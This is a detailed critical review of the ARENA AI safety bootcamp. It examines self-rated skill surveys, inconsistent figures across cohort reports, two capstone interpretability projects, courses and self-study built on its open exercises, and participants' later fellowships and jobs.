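There is also no comparison group. Strong programmers with five weeks free to study would probably have learned a good deal anyway. ARENA received 571 applications for the eighth cohort, and 27 people started. It could have sent the same two surveys to applicants who narrowly missed a place, since they had access to the same free exercises. Without a comparison of this kind, it is unclear how much of the gain in participants' ratings was due to the bootcamp.

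The last survey comes three weeks after the interpretability week ends, so the ratings at least reflect more than the excitement of finishing an exercise. ARENA hasn't published any later skill ratings, and its reports on the fourth to eighth cohorts include no follow-up survey of skills. O'Rourke and McDougall planned to contact the second cohort after about six months, mainly to ask about jobs and whether the skills had been useful in them.

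### A standard that moves

Some participants in the sixth cohort pointed out that a rating of 4 didn't mean the same thing before and after the program. As they learned more, they became aware of areas they hadn't known about, so their original scores now looked too high and the survey understated their progress. ARENA agreed and said the problem was difficult to solve robustly.

The error can also go the other way. In this invented example, all three people give themselves a 6 at the end:

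| Participant | Rating at the start | What they would now call that level | Gain in the survey | Gain by the later standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimated | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Judged accurately | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Underestimated | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

From the seventh cohort on, ARENA asked participants at the end how accurately they had rated their knowledge five weeks earlier. It was worried about the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate themselves. ARENA found no clear trend in the seventh cohort, where roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low or about right. In the eighth, according to ARENA, most people thought their first rating was broadly accurate, a significant minority thought they had underestimated themselves, and two thought they had overestimated. If those answers are right, the eighth cohort's starting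 ratings were slightly low overall, so its reported gains may be slightly too large.

The question was a good addition, but ARENA reported the answers as categories, so nobody can use them to correct the averages. Asking participants to re-rate their starting skill numerically would have made that possible. Even then, someone who had completed only ARENA's exercises might not yet know what good research requires, so their later standard could still be wrong.

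ARENA hasn't interpreted the starting scores consistently. The seventh cohort rated itself higher than earlier ones in reinforcement learning and evaluations. ARENA thought this fitted its impression that the group was particularly strong, though it acknowledged that self-assessment is an "imperfect mechanism". The eighth cohort rated itself lower, but ARENA said this didn't indicate a weaker group. It suggested that the many doctoral researchers from other fields were especially conscious of what they had yet to learn. That explanation is plausible, but if it's right, the scores at both the start and the end partly measure how modest people are.

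### Figures that disagree

Several numbers in ARENA's reports don't match:

- The sixth cohort's starting score for interpretability is 3.7 in the results but 3.4 in the passage on selection.
- In the same report, ARENA calls a teaching score of 8.7 its highest ever, then notes that the fifth cohort had given 9.3.
- The sixth cohort's overall enjoyment is 8.9 in its own report and 8.7 in the seventh cohort's.
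- The eighth cohort's final score for interpretability is 6.4 in the summary and 6.3 in the main text.

The first two probably have the same cause. The passage on selection gives starting scores of 3.4 for interpretability, 3.2 for reinforcement learning and 3.9 for evaluations, which are the fifth cohort's figures. The claim about the highest teaching score also appears in the fifth cohort's report, where it was true. ARENA seems to have written each report by editing the previous one and left a few lines unchanged. If so, 3.7 is the correct figure for the sixth cohort.

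These slips do not change the overall picture, but they give some reason to be cautious about the sentence on "competent practitioners", which may have been carried over in the same way. ARENA used that sentence for a cohort whose self-rated skill had risen by 2.4 points and for another whose rating had risen by 3.3.

### A capstone on a maze-solving network

O'Rourke and McDougall hoped that capstone projects would provide better evidence than surveys. They wrote that a successful project would show that participants understood the material deeply enough to work with it without supervision. They thought the second cohort's projects far exceeded expectations. Two of the interpretability projects have detailed write-ups.

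One participant's final project, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), looked for the parts of a network that determine where a mouse goes in a maze. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to guide the mouse to a piece of cheese, which was always in the five-by-five area at the top right during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes found it and sometimes went to the top right corner instead. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system performs well in training but pursues a different goal in new situations.

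Like activation patching, the method began with two inputs that differed in one respect. The participant moved a single wall so that the way to the cheese led up in one maze and right in the other, then looked for activations that changed. The network, which isn't a transformer, has layers that contain channels. Each channel is a grid of activations that responds to one kind of pattern. Channel 121, in the last such layer, stood out. Across the two mazes and their rotations, its activations added up to more than 35 when the way to the cheese led up, and to no more than 10.4 otherwise.

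Next, the participant looked at squares where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. In mazes like the training ones, when the total was above 30, the cheese was almost always up, and the mouse went up. In other mazes, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time when the total was above 30, but it usually missed the cheese.

Up to that point the evidence was only a correlation, so the participant made a prediction. If the cheese is in the bottom right corner, the mouse rarely needs to go up, and a channel that pushes it up should do more harm than good. Setting the channel to zero should therefore help. These are the results for 1,000 mazes:

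| | Original network found the cheese | Original network didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Changed network found it | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| Changed network didn't | 3.5% | 42.2% |

The success rate rose from 40% to 52%. Where the two networks had different results, the change helped about 4.5 times as often as it hurt. (The four figures add up to only 98%, but the missing 2% couldn't reverse the result.)

The write-up shows a fair amount of research judgment. The results for channel 73, which pushes the mouse right, looked so much like those for channel 121 that the participant "triple-checked" that the code wasn't computing the same thing twice. The participant also noted that the comparison between training-like and other mazes didn't control for how far away the cheese was, and called a later test that set 16 channels to zero "not very good" because some of them never normally come near zero. A more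 fundamental caveat the participant raised is that the program that generates the mazes always puts walls on some squares and corridors on others, so a network trained on less regular mazes might have no channel that simply means "go up".

Joseph Bloom and Paul Colognese mentored the participant's project, and McDougall commented on a draft. Another research group had already published work on the same network, and the participant thought the project probably wouldn't have happened without that group's software. A later academic paper on the network, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, presents results from the other group's earlier posts, not from the capstone. The capstone explained part of the behaviour but not why the channel responds to the route to the corner, which the participant considered looking into next.

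### A capstone on information flow

The second project, *Understanding the Information Flow inside Large Language Models* (2023), extended ARENA's exercises on indirect object identification. In a long prompt, the information a model needs may be spread over dozens of tokens, and two participants asked how it reaches the position where the model makes its prediction. They wanted a tool that would draw arrows between tokens to show which connections mattered.

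Their simplest method was to prevent one position from attending to another in every head and measure how the logit difference changed. If it fell, that connection had been increasing it. They first tried this on the sentence about Mary and John, because they knew from the published circuit which connections to expect. Four of the five expected connections were among the ten strongest. The fifth, between the two mentions of "John", also appeared, but its effect was only 0.1.

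Some arrows made no sense, such as one between "When" and "and". The participants suspected that blocking attention so early in the sentence had simply damaged the model, an effect they called "hemorrhage". They then tried replacing the information passing through a connection with information from a sentence about Felix, Sarah and Diego, instead of blocking the connection. That arrow disappeared, which supported their suspicion, although other unexpected arrows appeared.

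They then moved to a problem without a known answer. They gave Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, a page of Python code and had it choose which variable to pass to a function. The names didn't indicate the right choice, so the model had to combine the function's definition with the variable's. The map of individual tokens showed clusters around the two relevant definitions, but the links within these clusters were so weak that they would have been hidden if the participants had shown only the ten strongest links, as they usually did. When they grouped the tokens by line, the main arrows led from the relevant definitions to the function call. One strong arrow came from an unrelated function, and they couldn't explain it.

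This project shows how guided exercises can help with research. The participants used the circuit as a test case with a known answer, found where their method failed, and only then applied it to something new. A student who had completed set 1.4.1 would have been well prepared for this. The participants designed and carried out the experiments, but the original idea came from their mentor, Alexandre Variengien, one of the researchers who had found the circuit. They did the practical work in a week and published it as a forum post with code. They were careful about what they claimed and said that the work "lacks formal rigor".

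### Projects with a thinner record

The second cohort also produced a project on truthfulness, which looked for "truth directions" in GPT2-XL. It used methods from earlier work on inference-time intervention, which changes a model's activations as it generates text. O'Rourke and McDougall describe the project in a single sentence and give no result or mentor's name, so readers can't judge much about what its participants had learned. ARENA's exercises on linear probes now cover similar material.

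In another capstone, participants searched for vectors that steer a model's output. Bloom thought it was a good outcome for a week at the end of ARENA, because they had got some results, published them and connected them with existing literature. He also suggested finding the text that most strongly activated each vector, as an easy extra check.

Bloom thought serious follow-up would mean understanding what the vectors represent, perhaps by comparing them with the features that sparse autoencoders find. It would also mean scaling up the search and finding a use for it, such as bringing out a model's hidden abilities. He suggested these directions quickly, whereas a participant working alone would have had to think of them.

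Good capstones are hard to credit to the bootcamp for two further reasons. First, some participants were already researchers. The fifth cohort included eight people working in alignment research and four who had published work on AI safety. Second, ARENA chooses which projects to present. O'Rourke and McDougall listed four they found particularly impressive, and ARENA linked to two projects from the fourth cohort, which had 33 participants. Its reports on the next four cohorts don't describe any individual capstone. The projects therefore show what some participants could do with support, but not what a typical participant could do.

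### The plan to grade capstones

O'Rourke and McDougall had proposed a remedy for this. They wanted standard requirements for reporting on capstones, so that ARENA could test for independent research skill as well as understanding. They listed five things to evaluate:

- depth of understanding
- originality
- collaboration and organisation within the team
- clarity of communication and explanation, including whether others could replicate the results
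- research engineering and good coding practice

ARENA doesn't appear to have carried this out. The third cohort replicated papers instead of doing capstones. Capstones returned in the fourth cohort, but ARENA based its evaluation on surveys. It has never published grades for any cohort.

The criteria would have been better than self-ratings, but graders would also have needed to record who proposed the problem, who designed the experiments and who noticed the mistakes. Otherwise, the information-flow project might have scored well for originality even though the idea was Variengien's. None of the five criteria directly rewards doubting a result, though the maze project's best moments came from doing so.

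After the fourth cohort, ARENA thought many of the capstones could be published, and it planned to offer feedback, encourage participants to write up their work and help them find collaborators. The main changes it listed for the fifth cohort were about careers, housing and administration, and didn't include this support. Earlier, in 2023, McDougall wrote that nearly half of the second cohort were still working on their projects in some form, which suggests that they had chosen problems they cared about.

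### Requests for more time

Participants have often asked for longer projects. In the sixth cohort, eight of 27 people thought the programme was too short, mainly because they wanted two weeks of interpretability and more time for capstones. In the seventh, five of 29 thought it was too short, and some of them suggested a longer research sprint. In the eighth, six of 26 did, and several of them wanted to extend the capstone or other project work. Most people in each cohort were happy with the length, and ARENA has kept it at five weeks.

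The eighth cohort also had a hackathon, a short event at which people build or investigate something. Participants liked having two chances to run a self-contained research project. A second project lets them choose another problem, which the exercises rarely do, but it doesn't give them more time to work on any one problem.

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues for shifting the programme from teaching to research sprints. Its author, who has taken part in or taught on several AI safety programmes, including ARENA, still considers the existing course obviously valuable. James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, thought that one potential applicant who seemed able to learn interpretability alone probably had better ways to improve at it, though ARENA could still offer them practice in other subjects and a week-long capstone with advisors.

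Since the fifth cohort, capstone week has also included careers talks and meetings with former participants, so participants have fewer than five full days for research. That leaves little time to discover that an idea doesn't work and try another. The participant who studied the maze network watched the mazes for a week, about as long as a whole capstone, before noticing the regularities in them.

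## Use of the open materials for self-study and other courses

About 175 people attended ARENA's first eight cohorts. Many more have used its exercises without attending, either alone or in courses that other groups built from them. ARENA published the material because it had far more applicants than places and thought the field needed a way to train talented people in larger numbers.

### What ARENA publishes

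The exercises are in a public code repository and also come as notebooks that open in Google Colab, a service that runs Python on Google's computers through a web browser. Students can open a second notebook with solutions at any point. The linear probes set is too large for Colab's free tier, but ARENA provides the computing power at the bootcamp.

The explanations used to be on separate pages for each chapter, built with Streamlit. In 2026, after the seventh cohort, ARENA moved everything to a single learning platform. It keeps the old pages online so that existing links still work. However, it no longer updates them, so anyone who follows an old link may miss the newest exercises. ARENA also plans to add user accounts and progress trackers.

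People studying alone set their own timetable. ARENA's Slack group has channels for individual chapters, suggestions and finding study partners. The monthly interpretability problems also gave people outside the bootcamp something to investigate without step-by-step instructions.

The only usage figures are from 2023, when O'Rourke and McDougall counted over 300 members in the Slack group and over 2,800 unique visitors to the site with the exercises. Neither figure measures how many people completed an exercise, and ARENA gave no newer figures in its reports on the sixth, seventh and eighth cohorts.

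O'Rourke and McDougall also reported that 6 of Neel Nanda's 15 research fellows at MATS, who had used the material extensively during their training phase, rated it among their three most helpful resources. This figure is more informative because the fellows were preparing for interpretability research and so were in a good position to judge. But they were training as a group under Nanda, whose tutorials had supplied much of the material, so their experience is weak evidence of how well it works for someone studying alone.

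For years ARENA put most of its effort into the bootcamp and, by its own account, just made the materials available to everyone else. In its report on the sixth cohort, ARENA concluded that small further improvements to the bootcamp were worth less than better support for self-studiers and "ARENA satellites", its name for outside programmes that teach its material. It planned exercises for a broader audience than bootcamp participants.

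### Courses built on the exercises

By 2023, ML4Good, another AI safety bootcamp, and people planning an interpretability programme in Southeast Asia had asked to use parts of ARENA's material. According to *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, anyone running an independent version has to credit ARENA and make clear that it isn't an official ARENA programme.

The best-documented course using ARENA's materials is the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a part-time course for people who can't leave a job, a degree or a family for a month. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes its first run, in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met on 14 Saturdays, from 9:30 to 5:00, for a lecture and pair programming, with a teaching assistant available online. Outside the project weeks, they studied alone for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes a week.

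Each Saturday covered about one day of ARENA's course. The full five weeks would have taken 25 Saturdays at that rate, so the organisers left out reinforcement learning and concentrated on what they considered the core. They set aside three weeks for projects and 11 for exercises, compared with 20 taught days at ARENA.

Of the 21 people who started, 19 finished. That is a high rate for a part-time course, but finishing meant attending at least 10 sessions and presenting a project, not completing every exercise. Participants also paid a deposit of 150 Australian dollars and got 165 back if they finished. The course cost about 900 Australian dollars per person, excluding the organisers' time, which they volunteered or covered from other grants.

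In weekly surveys, participants were moderately to very confident that they could explain the material to a newcomer. They had the most trouble with OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. By the end, 15 of the 19 were more motivated to work in AI safety. One was less motivated, mainly because the curriculum was difficult.

Participants chose their own projects, which ranged from evaluation benchmarks to steering models with probes. Three found part-time AI safety work as a direct result of their projects. The organisers thought ready-made project proposals might lead to better results next time. They might, but participants who took one would not have to choose a problem themselves, which is one of the few parts of the course that calls for research judgment.

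TARA has since grown quickly. For its first round of 2026, TARA (2026) reported accepting about 75 people across six cities in the Asia-Pacific region. In *Zac Broeren's Quick Takes*, a call for applicants to a later round listed twelve target cities, including Tokyo, Bangalore and Auckland.

ARBOx, in Oxford, instead compresses the material into two weeks. In the first week of its second run, participants spent a day each on image networks, transformers, induction heads, indirect object identification and another interpretability topic. The second week had two days of reinforcement learning and three of project work. One of its organisers, commenting under *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, reported that 14 of 19 survey respondents were happy with the length and the other five wanted a longer course. On average, participants gave 9.15 out of 10 when asked whether the course had helped them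 develop technical skills. These ratings were collected at the end of the course and have the same weaknesses as ARENA's own. The organisers were carrying out a six-month follow-up.

ARBOx raises the question of how much the remaining three weeks of ARENA add. A former ARENA participant and teaching assistant argued in the same discussion that a few of the notebooks contain most of the value. This participant had seen only two of the five or six large notebooks offered in the last three days of the interpretability week, but could later help people who got stuck on the others after skimming the start of each. The ARBOx organiser agreed that many participants get more than 40% of ARENA's value in 40% of the time, but thought most would learn more from the full course if they had five weeks to spare. Being able to help someone after skimming a notebook also doesn't show that the helper could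 use the method on a new problem.

CAMBRIA, run by the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, falls between the two in length. *Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker*, an events listing, lists two three-week cohorts for summer 2026, one in New York and one in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Both cover interpretability and reinforcement learning, and both provide housing, meals and teaching assistants. The listing includes no results from either cohort.

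The independent guide arena-in-12-weeks reduces support much further. In July 2026 its front page, *ARENA in 12 weeks*, offered a study group for people who knew Python but had never trained a neural network. Groups of two or three would read an explanation during the week, then meet for three to four hours to work through the official notebook without teaching assistants. They didn't have to finish it and could look at the solutions whenever they got stuck. By September, the guide had become a self-paced course that anyone could start at any time, though the last three weeks were unfinished.

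Informal groups also use the exercises. On a web page called *ARENA*, one programmer recalls joining a study group at the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers in New York. The page lists the chapters and some further reading, but does not include how long the group lasted or how much of the material it covered.

These are the main differences between the more structured versions:

| Course | Length | Material | Teaching support | Time for projects |
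|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | 5 weeks, full time | Fundamentals, interpretability, reinforcement learning, evaluations | Teaching assistants in the room | 1 week, shared with careers events |
| CAMBRIA | 3 weeks, in person | Interpretability, reinforcement learning | Teaching assistants | Not listed |
| ARBOx | 2 weeks, in person | Core interpretability, some reinforcement learning | Teaching assistants | 3 days |
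| TARA | 14 Saturdays, plus private study | Core exercises without reinforcement learning | One teaching assistant, online | 3 weeks |
| arena-in-12-weeks | 12 weeks, part time | Core exercises from all five chapters | None | None listed |

ARBOx and TARA cut exercises heavily but kept time for projects. Projects take up three of ARBOx's ten days, a larger share than at ARENA. The twelve-week guide covers more of ARENA's subjects but has no separate project, so someone who follows it exactly would get little practice in choosing a problem.

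### How long people think they would need alone

On the last day, ARENA asks participants how long they would have needed to reach the same level by themselves. These are the average answers in weeks, starting with the fifth cohort, when ARENA reported a total of 9.3:

| Cohort | Fundamentals | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 9.3 |
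| 6.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 10.8 |
| 7.0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| 8.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 9.6 |

Participants estimated that the bootcamp, which spends a week on each subject, had taught them a little over twice as fast as they could have taught themselves. Their estimate of the total self-study time excludes the capstone. The fourth cohort gave a similar estimate of 10.2 weeks for self-study, and ARENA specified that this was the time needed even with access to its material.

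These numbers are weak evidence because participants were guessing about something they hadn't done. They had also chosen to attend a bootcamp. People who learn easily from notebooks had less reason to apply and might have given lower estimates. But people often underestimate how long a task will take, so the true figures could be higher.

The level participants were asked to match also varies. In the eighth cohort, the estimate for interpretability fell to 2.4 weeks, although ARENA had just added three exercise sets to that part of the course. ARENA noted the fall but didn't explain it. Some participants in that cohort had completed only about half of the material, and people who learn less from a course need less time to match what they learned. The cohort also had more academics than earlier ones, who may be more used to studying alone.

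The former teaching assistant who commented on ARBOx put a day at ARENA at roughly six hours of work. If participants were thinking of weeks with five such days, the seventh cohort's 3.2 weeks for interpretability comes to about 96 hours. Someone with a job and five free hours a week would need about 19 weeks for interpretability alone, and just over a year for the whole course.

The most serious problem is that the question doesn't account for people who would not finish. TARA asked about this directly, and its 19 finishers put their chance of completing the ARENA curriculum independently at 41.8% on average, with nine putting it at 30% or lower. These are still guesses by people who had just finished a course with weekly meetings, but the question is a better one because a student who takes twice as long alone still learns the material, unlike one who gives up in the second week.

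One participant in the eighth cohort wrote that ARENA's main benefit to their learning was that the programme "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than that it made learning the material much faster. Another doubted they would have learned "even 10%" of the material alone. ARENA considers structure and motivation a key part of what the bootcamp adds, and a reason to expand it.

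ARENA's James Hindmarch similarly doubted, in the discussion under *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, that the exercises would work as an entry requirement, because people generally struggle to get through them alone. He also mentioned an unpublished ARENA analysis of applicants close to the admission threshold, which found that attending made a difference to what they did later. The surveys lack this kind of comparison. But Hindmarch acknowledged that having ARENA on a CV could also explain the effect.

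### People who studied alone

A few people have described studying the materials on their own. In *ARENA learning experience*, one learner logged 42.7 hours on the 2023 version of the course: 8.7 on fundamentals, 8 on transformers and interpretability, 16 on reinforcement learning and 10 on training at scale. Of the 8 hours, they spent 3 building a transformer and 5 on induction heads. The learner wrote that this material gave them a new way of understanding language models. But they found some of it hard to follow and did not want to spend much more time on interpretability for the moment, so they skipped several exercises and moved on to reinforcement learning.

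This person did only the opening sets of a chapter that took the second cohort eight days. They spent about as many hours on it as a bootcamp participant does in a day and a half, and learned that they would rather work on something else. That is a good use of free exercises, though a completion rate would count it as a failure. Unlike bootcamp participants, who follow a timetable, they had to decide for themselves when to stop.

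Another self-studier moved towards research before finishing the exercises. *On Learning Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a plan that pairs each paper with an ARENA notebook on the same ideas, starting with Anthropic's mathematical framework for transformers. The exercises check whether the learner understands a paper well enough to apply it. The learner has Claude Code, an AI coding agent, write most of the code for the accompanying project, partly to find out how much work they can delegate without losing understanding.

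The learner plans to test whether a circuit found on one prompt also works on other prompts that need the same computation. Researchers have raised a similar doubt about the indirect object circuit. The learner took the question from a 2025 Anthropic paper, whose method for tracing circuits succeeded on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Choosing a published open problem is sensible for a newcomer, and no exercise had told the learner to do it. The page describes only a plan, so it is too early to tell how well they chose.

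Kaieda also worked with an AI assistant and went beyond the exercises to investigate odd results. All three people kept a log or wrote up their work. Someone who gives up after an hour has little reason to do that, so these three are probably more persistent than most people who open a course notebook.

ARENA hasn't published a completion rate for people who study alone, or any record of what they did afterwards. The planned progress trackers could show how many people finish each exercise set. Later careers will be harder to follow, because anyone can download the exercises and work through them without ARENA knowing.

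## Fellowships and jobs after the bootcamp

ARENA publishes more about its participants' careers than about people who study its exercises on their own. But most of its figures come from a survey on the last day of each cohort, when few participants have had time to find a job. The figures also include jobs that participants had secured before they arrived.

### The first two cohorts

The best account of later careers covers the smallest cohort. In a comment under O’Rourke and McDougall's report on the second cohort, McDougall listed what the first cohort's five full-time participants had done in the year or so since. Some had done several of these things:

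- internships at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley
- work with the alignment researcher Owain Evans, including on recent papers
- building a community around open-source interpretability tools
- an interpretability job at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group
- research at MATS
- a work trial at Leap Labs, an interpretability company
- funded independent research on eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows)

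All five went on to work in the field, which is a good result, although McDougall didn't say who did what or what they had planned before the course. Only the last item is explicitly independent research. Several of the others, such as the internships and MATS, involve working under someone more experienced.

Soon after the second cohort finished, recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic asked ARENA whether any of its participants might suit them. OpenAI hired one for its DC Evals team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. Another reached the final interview rounds for a research engineering job at DeepMind, and several went on to the ERA fellowship, a summer research programme in Cambridge. Many of the others were undergraduates, so O'Rourke and McDougall didn't expect them to have jobs for at least a year or two.

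### Offers on the last day

Since the fourth cohort, ARENA has asked participants on the last day whether they have a confirmed full-time position in AI safety that starts within four months. The table also shows how many were in a hiring process and how many were applying for safety jobs or planning to:

| Cohort | Participants | Confirmed positions | When they got them | In a hiring process | Applying or planning to |
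|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 33 | 4 | Not stated | Not reported | 24 |
| 5.0 | 28 | 8 | Mostly before the course | Not reported | 19 |
| 6.0 | 27 | 4 | Not stated | At least 2, both through ARENA | 23 |
| 7.0 | 29 | None reported | – | 4, one through ARENA | 24 or 25 |
| 8.0 | 26 | 6 | All before the course | 6, two through ARENA | 13 |

The fourth column matters most. ARENA explained in its report on the fifth cohort that most of the eight people with positions already had them when they arrived, and had come largely because the course would help them do those jobs. They were mainly research scientists and doctoral students, and some were continuing work they already did. In the eighth cohort, all six offers predated the course, according to a footnote in ARENA's report.

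ARENA presented the fourth cohort's four positions as a sign of success and was pleased to see people move into safety roles so soon after the course. One reader was impressed that four people had completed full hiring processes in about four weeks, and asked how they had done it. The later reports suggest that some of the four may have had their offers before they arrived.

The number of offers on the last day probably depends more on whom ARENA admitted than on how good the course was. The seventh cohort enjoyed the course more than any other cohort. Its participants also agreed most strongly that the course had put them in a better position to work in technical AI safety, with an average of 9.1 out of 10, compared with 8.6 to 8.9 in the fifth, sixth and eighth cohorts. Yet ARENA reported no confirmed positions for them.

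A better measure is the number of hiring processes that participants themselves attribute to being at ARENA. There were at least five among the 82 people in the last three cohorts. ARENA also mentions a part-time safety role that someone in the sixth cohort found as a result of the course. In its report on the eighth cohort, ARENA calls the two people whose hiring processes began at ARENA "counterfactual placements", meaning jobs they wouldn't otherwise have got, but this is premature because they didn't have the jobs yet.

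The last-day survey must also miss many outcomes, because at least half the people in every cohort were still applying or planning to apply. ARENA says it expects a fuller picture of the eighth cohort to emerge over several months, but it hasn't yet published one for any cohort since the first. In its call for applicants to the seventh cohort, ARENA (2025) lists where former participants have gone, including fellowships at MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal, and engineering jobs at Apollo Research, the evaluation group METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Some have founded their own organisations. ARENA doesn't say how many people the list covers.

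Counts from the fellowships would help but are hard to find. MATS (2026) analyzes survey responses from 123 of its alumni, but it groups the alumni by MATS cohort, not by the courses they took beforehand.

### Individual careers

Liza Tennant, who had a background in reinforcement learning research at University College London, took part in the fifth cohort in spring 2025. By the sixth cohort that September, Tennant was a researcher at Google DeepMind, and has given a guest talk in the reinforcement learning week of every cohort since.

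ARENA can take little credit for Tennant's expertise in reinforcement learning, because Tennant gave a guest talk on the subject while a participant in the fifth cohort. The course may have helped in other ways, since Tennant's capstone was in a different area, emergent misalignment. ARENA doesn't say whether Tennant already had the DeepMind job during the course. Similarly, Alex Modell of Imperial College, a participant in the sixth cohort, gave one of the three guest talks in its interpretability week.

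*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* was written by someone with a less conventional career. In about eighteen months, they took part in, taught on or led projects in seven AI safety programmes, including ARENA, and then became a research manager at MATS. They probably learned something from each programme, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit among them.

### Arriving from a fellowship

Many participants take ARENA before a mentored fellowship, which is how it is usually described, but others come to it after a fellowship or other safety work. In the eighth cohort, eight people came from AI safety jobs or fellowships, including some who were doing independent research or had recently finished another safety programme. The fifth cohort had eight alignment researchers, the sixth had one, and the seventh had three safety researchers.

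These people presumably wanted something their research hadn't given them. ARENA says the eighth cohort drew more heavily than earlier ones on people already in safety who wanted to deepen their machine-learning skills. One fifth-cohort participant who had been in another programme reported learning a lot more at ARENA about the kind of work expected of a safety researcher. In 2023, when the second cohort shared an office with MATS, many MATS participants also wanted to study ARENA's exercises.

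This complicates the idea that engineering practice comes first and research judgment later. A researcher who has already chosen a problem may get more from an exercise on activation patching, because they have a use for it in mind. So when a former ARENA participant produces good research, the judgment behind it may have come from a fellowship before the bootcamp.

### Skills and admission to fellowships

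ARENA could help someone's career by teaching them skills, giving them a credential, introducing them to people or showing them whether they like the work. Its main purpose is to teach skills, and MATS's selection process gives a rough idea of how much those skills might help.

About 2,200 people applied to the tenth MATS cohort, which ran in summer 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers. For applicants to its empirical research track, MATS combined scores that language models had assigned using fixed criteria:

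score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering made up half of technical execution, or 17.5% of the total. If each part is scored out of 100, someone who raised their engineering score by 20 points at ARENA would gain 3.5 points overall. The same improvement in research skills would raise their total by as much as 10 points.

MATS also multiplied the research score by 1, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on how closely an applicant's experience matched the projects they had applied for. A research score of 60 would add 30 points to the total for someone with directly relevant experience, but 18 for someone whose experience was only distantly related. A capstone in interpretability might therefore help an applicant from another field more than the exercises would, if MATS treated a week's project as relevant experience. MATS doesn't say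 whether it would. The roughly 600 highest-scoring applicants went on to the next stage, where mentors chose among those who had applied to them.

### Credentials

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues that the bootcamp benefits the field most as a signal to other programmes, because it mainly identifies promising people and fellowships rely on its judgment. The evidence given is that many participants have done safety research before they arrive, and that at least four people who had taken ARBOx, the two-week version of the course, were in competitive fellowships: one in Anthropic's programme, two at LASR Labs and one at MATS. If two weeks are enough, the skills taught in the other three weeks of ARENA may not be what gets people into fellowships.

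ARENA's James Hindmarch drew the opposite conclusion from the same four people's success, which he thought showed that completing a structured curriculum makes someone a better applicant. He also doubted that ARBOx was as strong a credential as ARENA, which would make signalling a poor explanation for their success. The post's author replied that the four would probably have had a very good chance of getting into those fellowships without ARBOx, because ARBOx, ARENA and the fellowships all select for similar qualities.

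An ARBOx organiser suggested that much of the course's value comes from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction. These probably don't grow in proportion to the course's length, which could explain why such a short course places people so well. The outcomes of four successful people fit all three explanations equally well.

ARENA introduced a LinkedIn certificate for its fifth cohort, so it clearly sees some value in credentials. This is reasonable, since an employer with hundreds of applicants needs some way to choose, and someone without a relevant degree may struggle to prove that they can do the work. But if the certificate mostly helps its holders get chosen over equally good applicants, it benefits them much more than the field.

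Even a research fellowship helps people's careers partly through connections and validation. When MATS asked its alumni how it had affected their careers, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concluded that connections and validation dominated. Skill was the most common single answer, but the other three together were given more than twice as often. The alumni who responded were probably more engaged and successful than most, as MATS acknowledges.

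### Contacts at LISA

ARENA runs at LISA, a shared office, so participants work in the same building as many of the people they might later work for. Apollo Research and the course provider BlueDot Impact have offices there, as do LASR Labs, Pivotal and several other programmes. About 80 to 100 people worked in the space during the fourth cohort.

Some of the contact is planned. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo and Matthew Wearden of MATS gave careers talks to the eighth cohort and answered questions about applying for jobs. Former participants who now work in safety also talk one-to-one with current ones. In a review of a 2024 programme, MATS describes events in the wider LISA office, with a weekly series of short talks by its own researchers and others there, and regular Thursday talks by organisations such as Apollo and BlueDot.

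Participants also meet researchers and learn about the field informally, often over lunch. One in the fourth cohort met a LASR team working on something very similar to their own project elsewhere, and learned from them. One in the sixth said that ARENA had "opened a door for me into the UK mech interp research community". In the eighth, participants repeatedly said they learned most about the field at shared meals, and one said they had become aware of opportunities they would otherwise have missed. The office has become popular, and four people complained that it was crowded.

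Since the fourth cohort, participants' average ratings for being at LISA have been between 8.9 and 9.9 out of 10. In the sixth cohort, personal connections were the most common answer when participants were asked what had been most valuable. Fourteen of 26 people mentioned them, and 11 mentioned technical skills.

Contacts most plausibly explain the hiring processes that participants attribute to ARENA. ARENA links all three from the seventh and eighth cohorts to being based at the bootcamp or LISA. Someone who learns the same material at home would miss these opportunities. Conversations with researchers may also teach some research judgment, since people explain over lunch why they dropped a project or distrust a result, which notebooks rarely include.

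### Testing whether the work suits someone

Five weeks of full-time work on safety problems also lets people find out whether they like it. In the eighth cohort, 18 of 26 participants said their career goals had shifted at least partly, and four called the change significant. One participant now planned to work on the overlap between AI safety and biosecurity. Some people in the second cohort became more interested in governance during the course, which surprised the organisers, who had meant to train technical researchers.

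Two participants in the fourth cohort became less sure that safety was the right field for them. ARENA considers this a useful outcome, and I think few people would disagree, but counting jobs can't capture it as a success.

### What selection does to the figures

ARENA has become much harder to get into:

| Cohort | Applications | Selected | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | about 350 | 33 | 9% |
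| 5.0 | about 350 | 33 | 9% |
| 6.0 | about 280 | 31 | 11% |
| 7.0 | about 370 | 34 | 9% |
| 8.0 | 571 | 35 | 6% |

(The summary of the report on the eighth cohort mentions 30 offers, but the main text says that ARENA selected 35 people and eight couldn't attend, which matches the 27 who started.)

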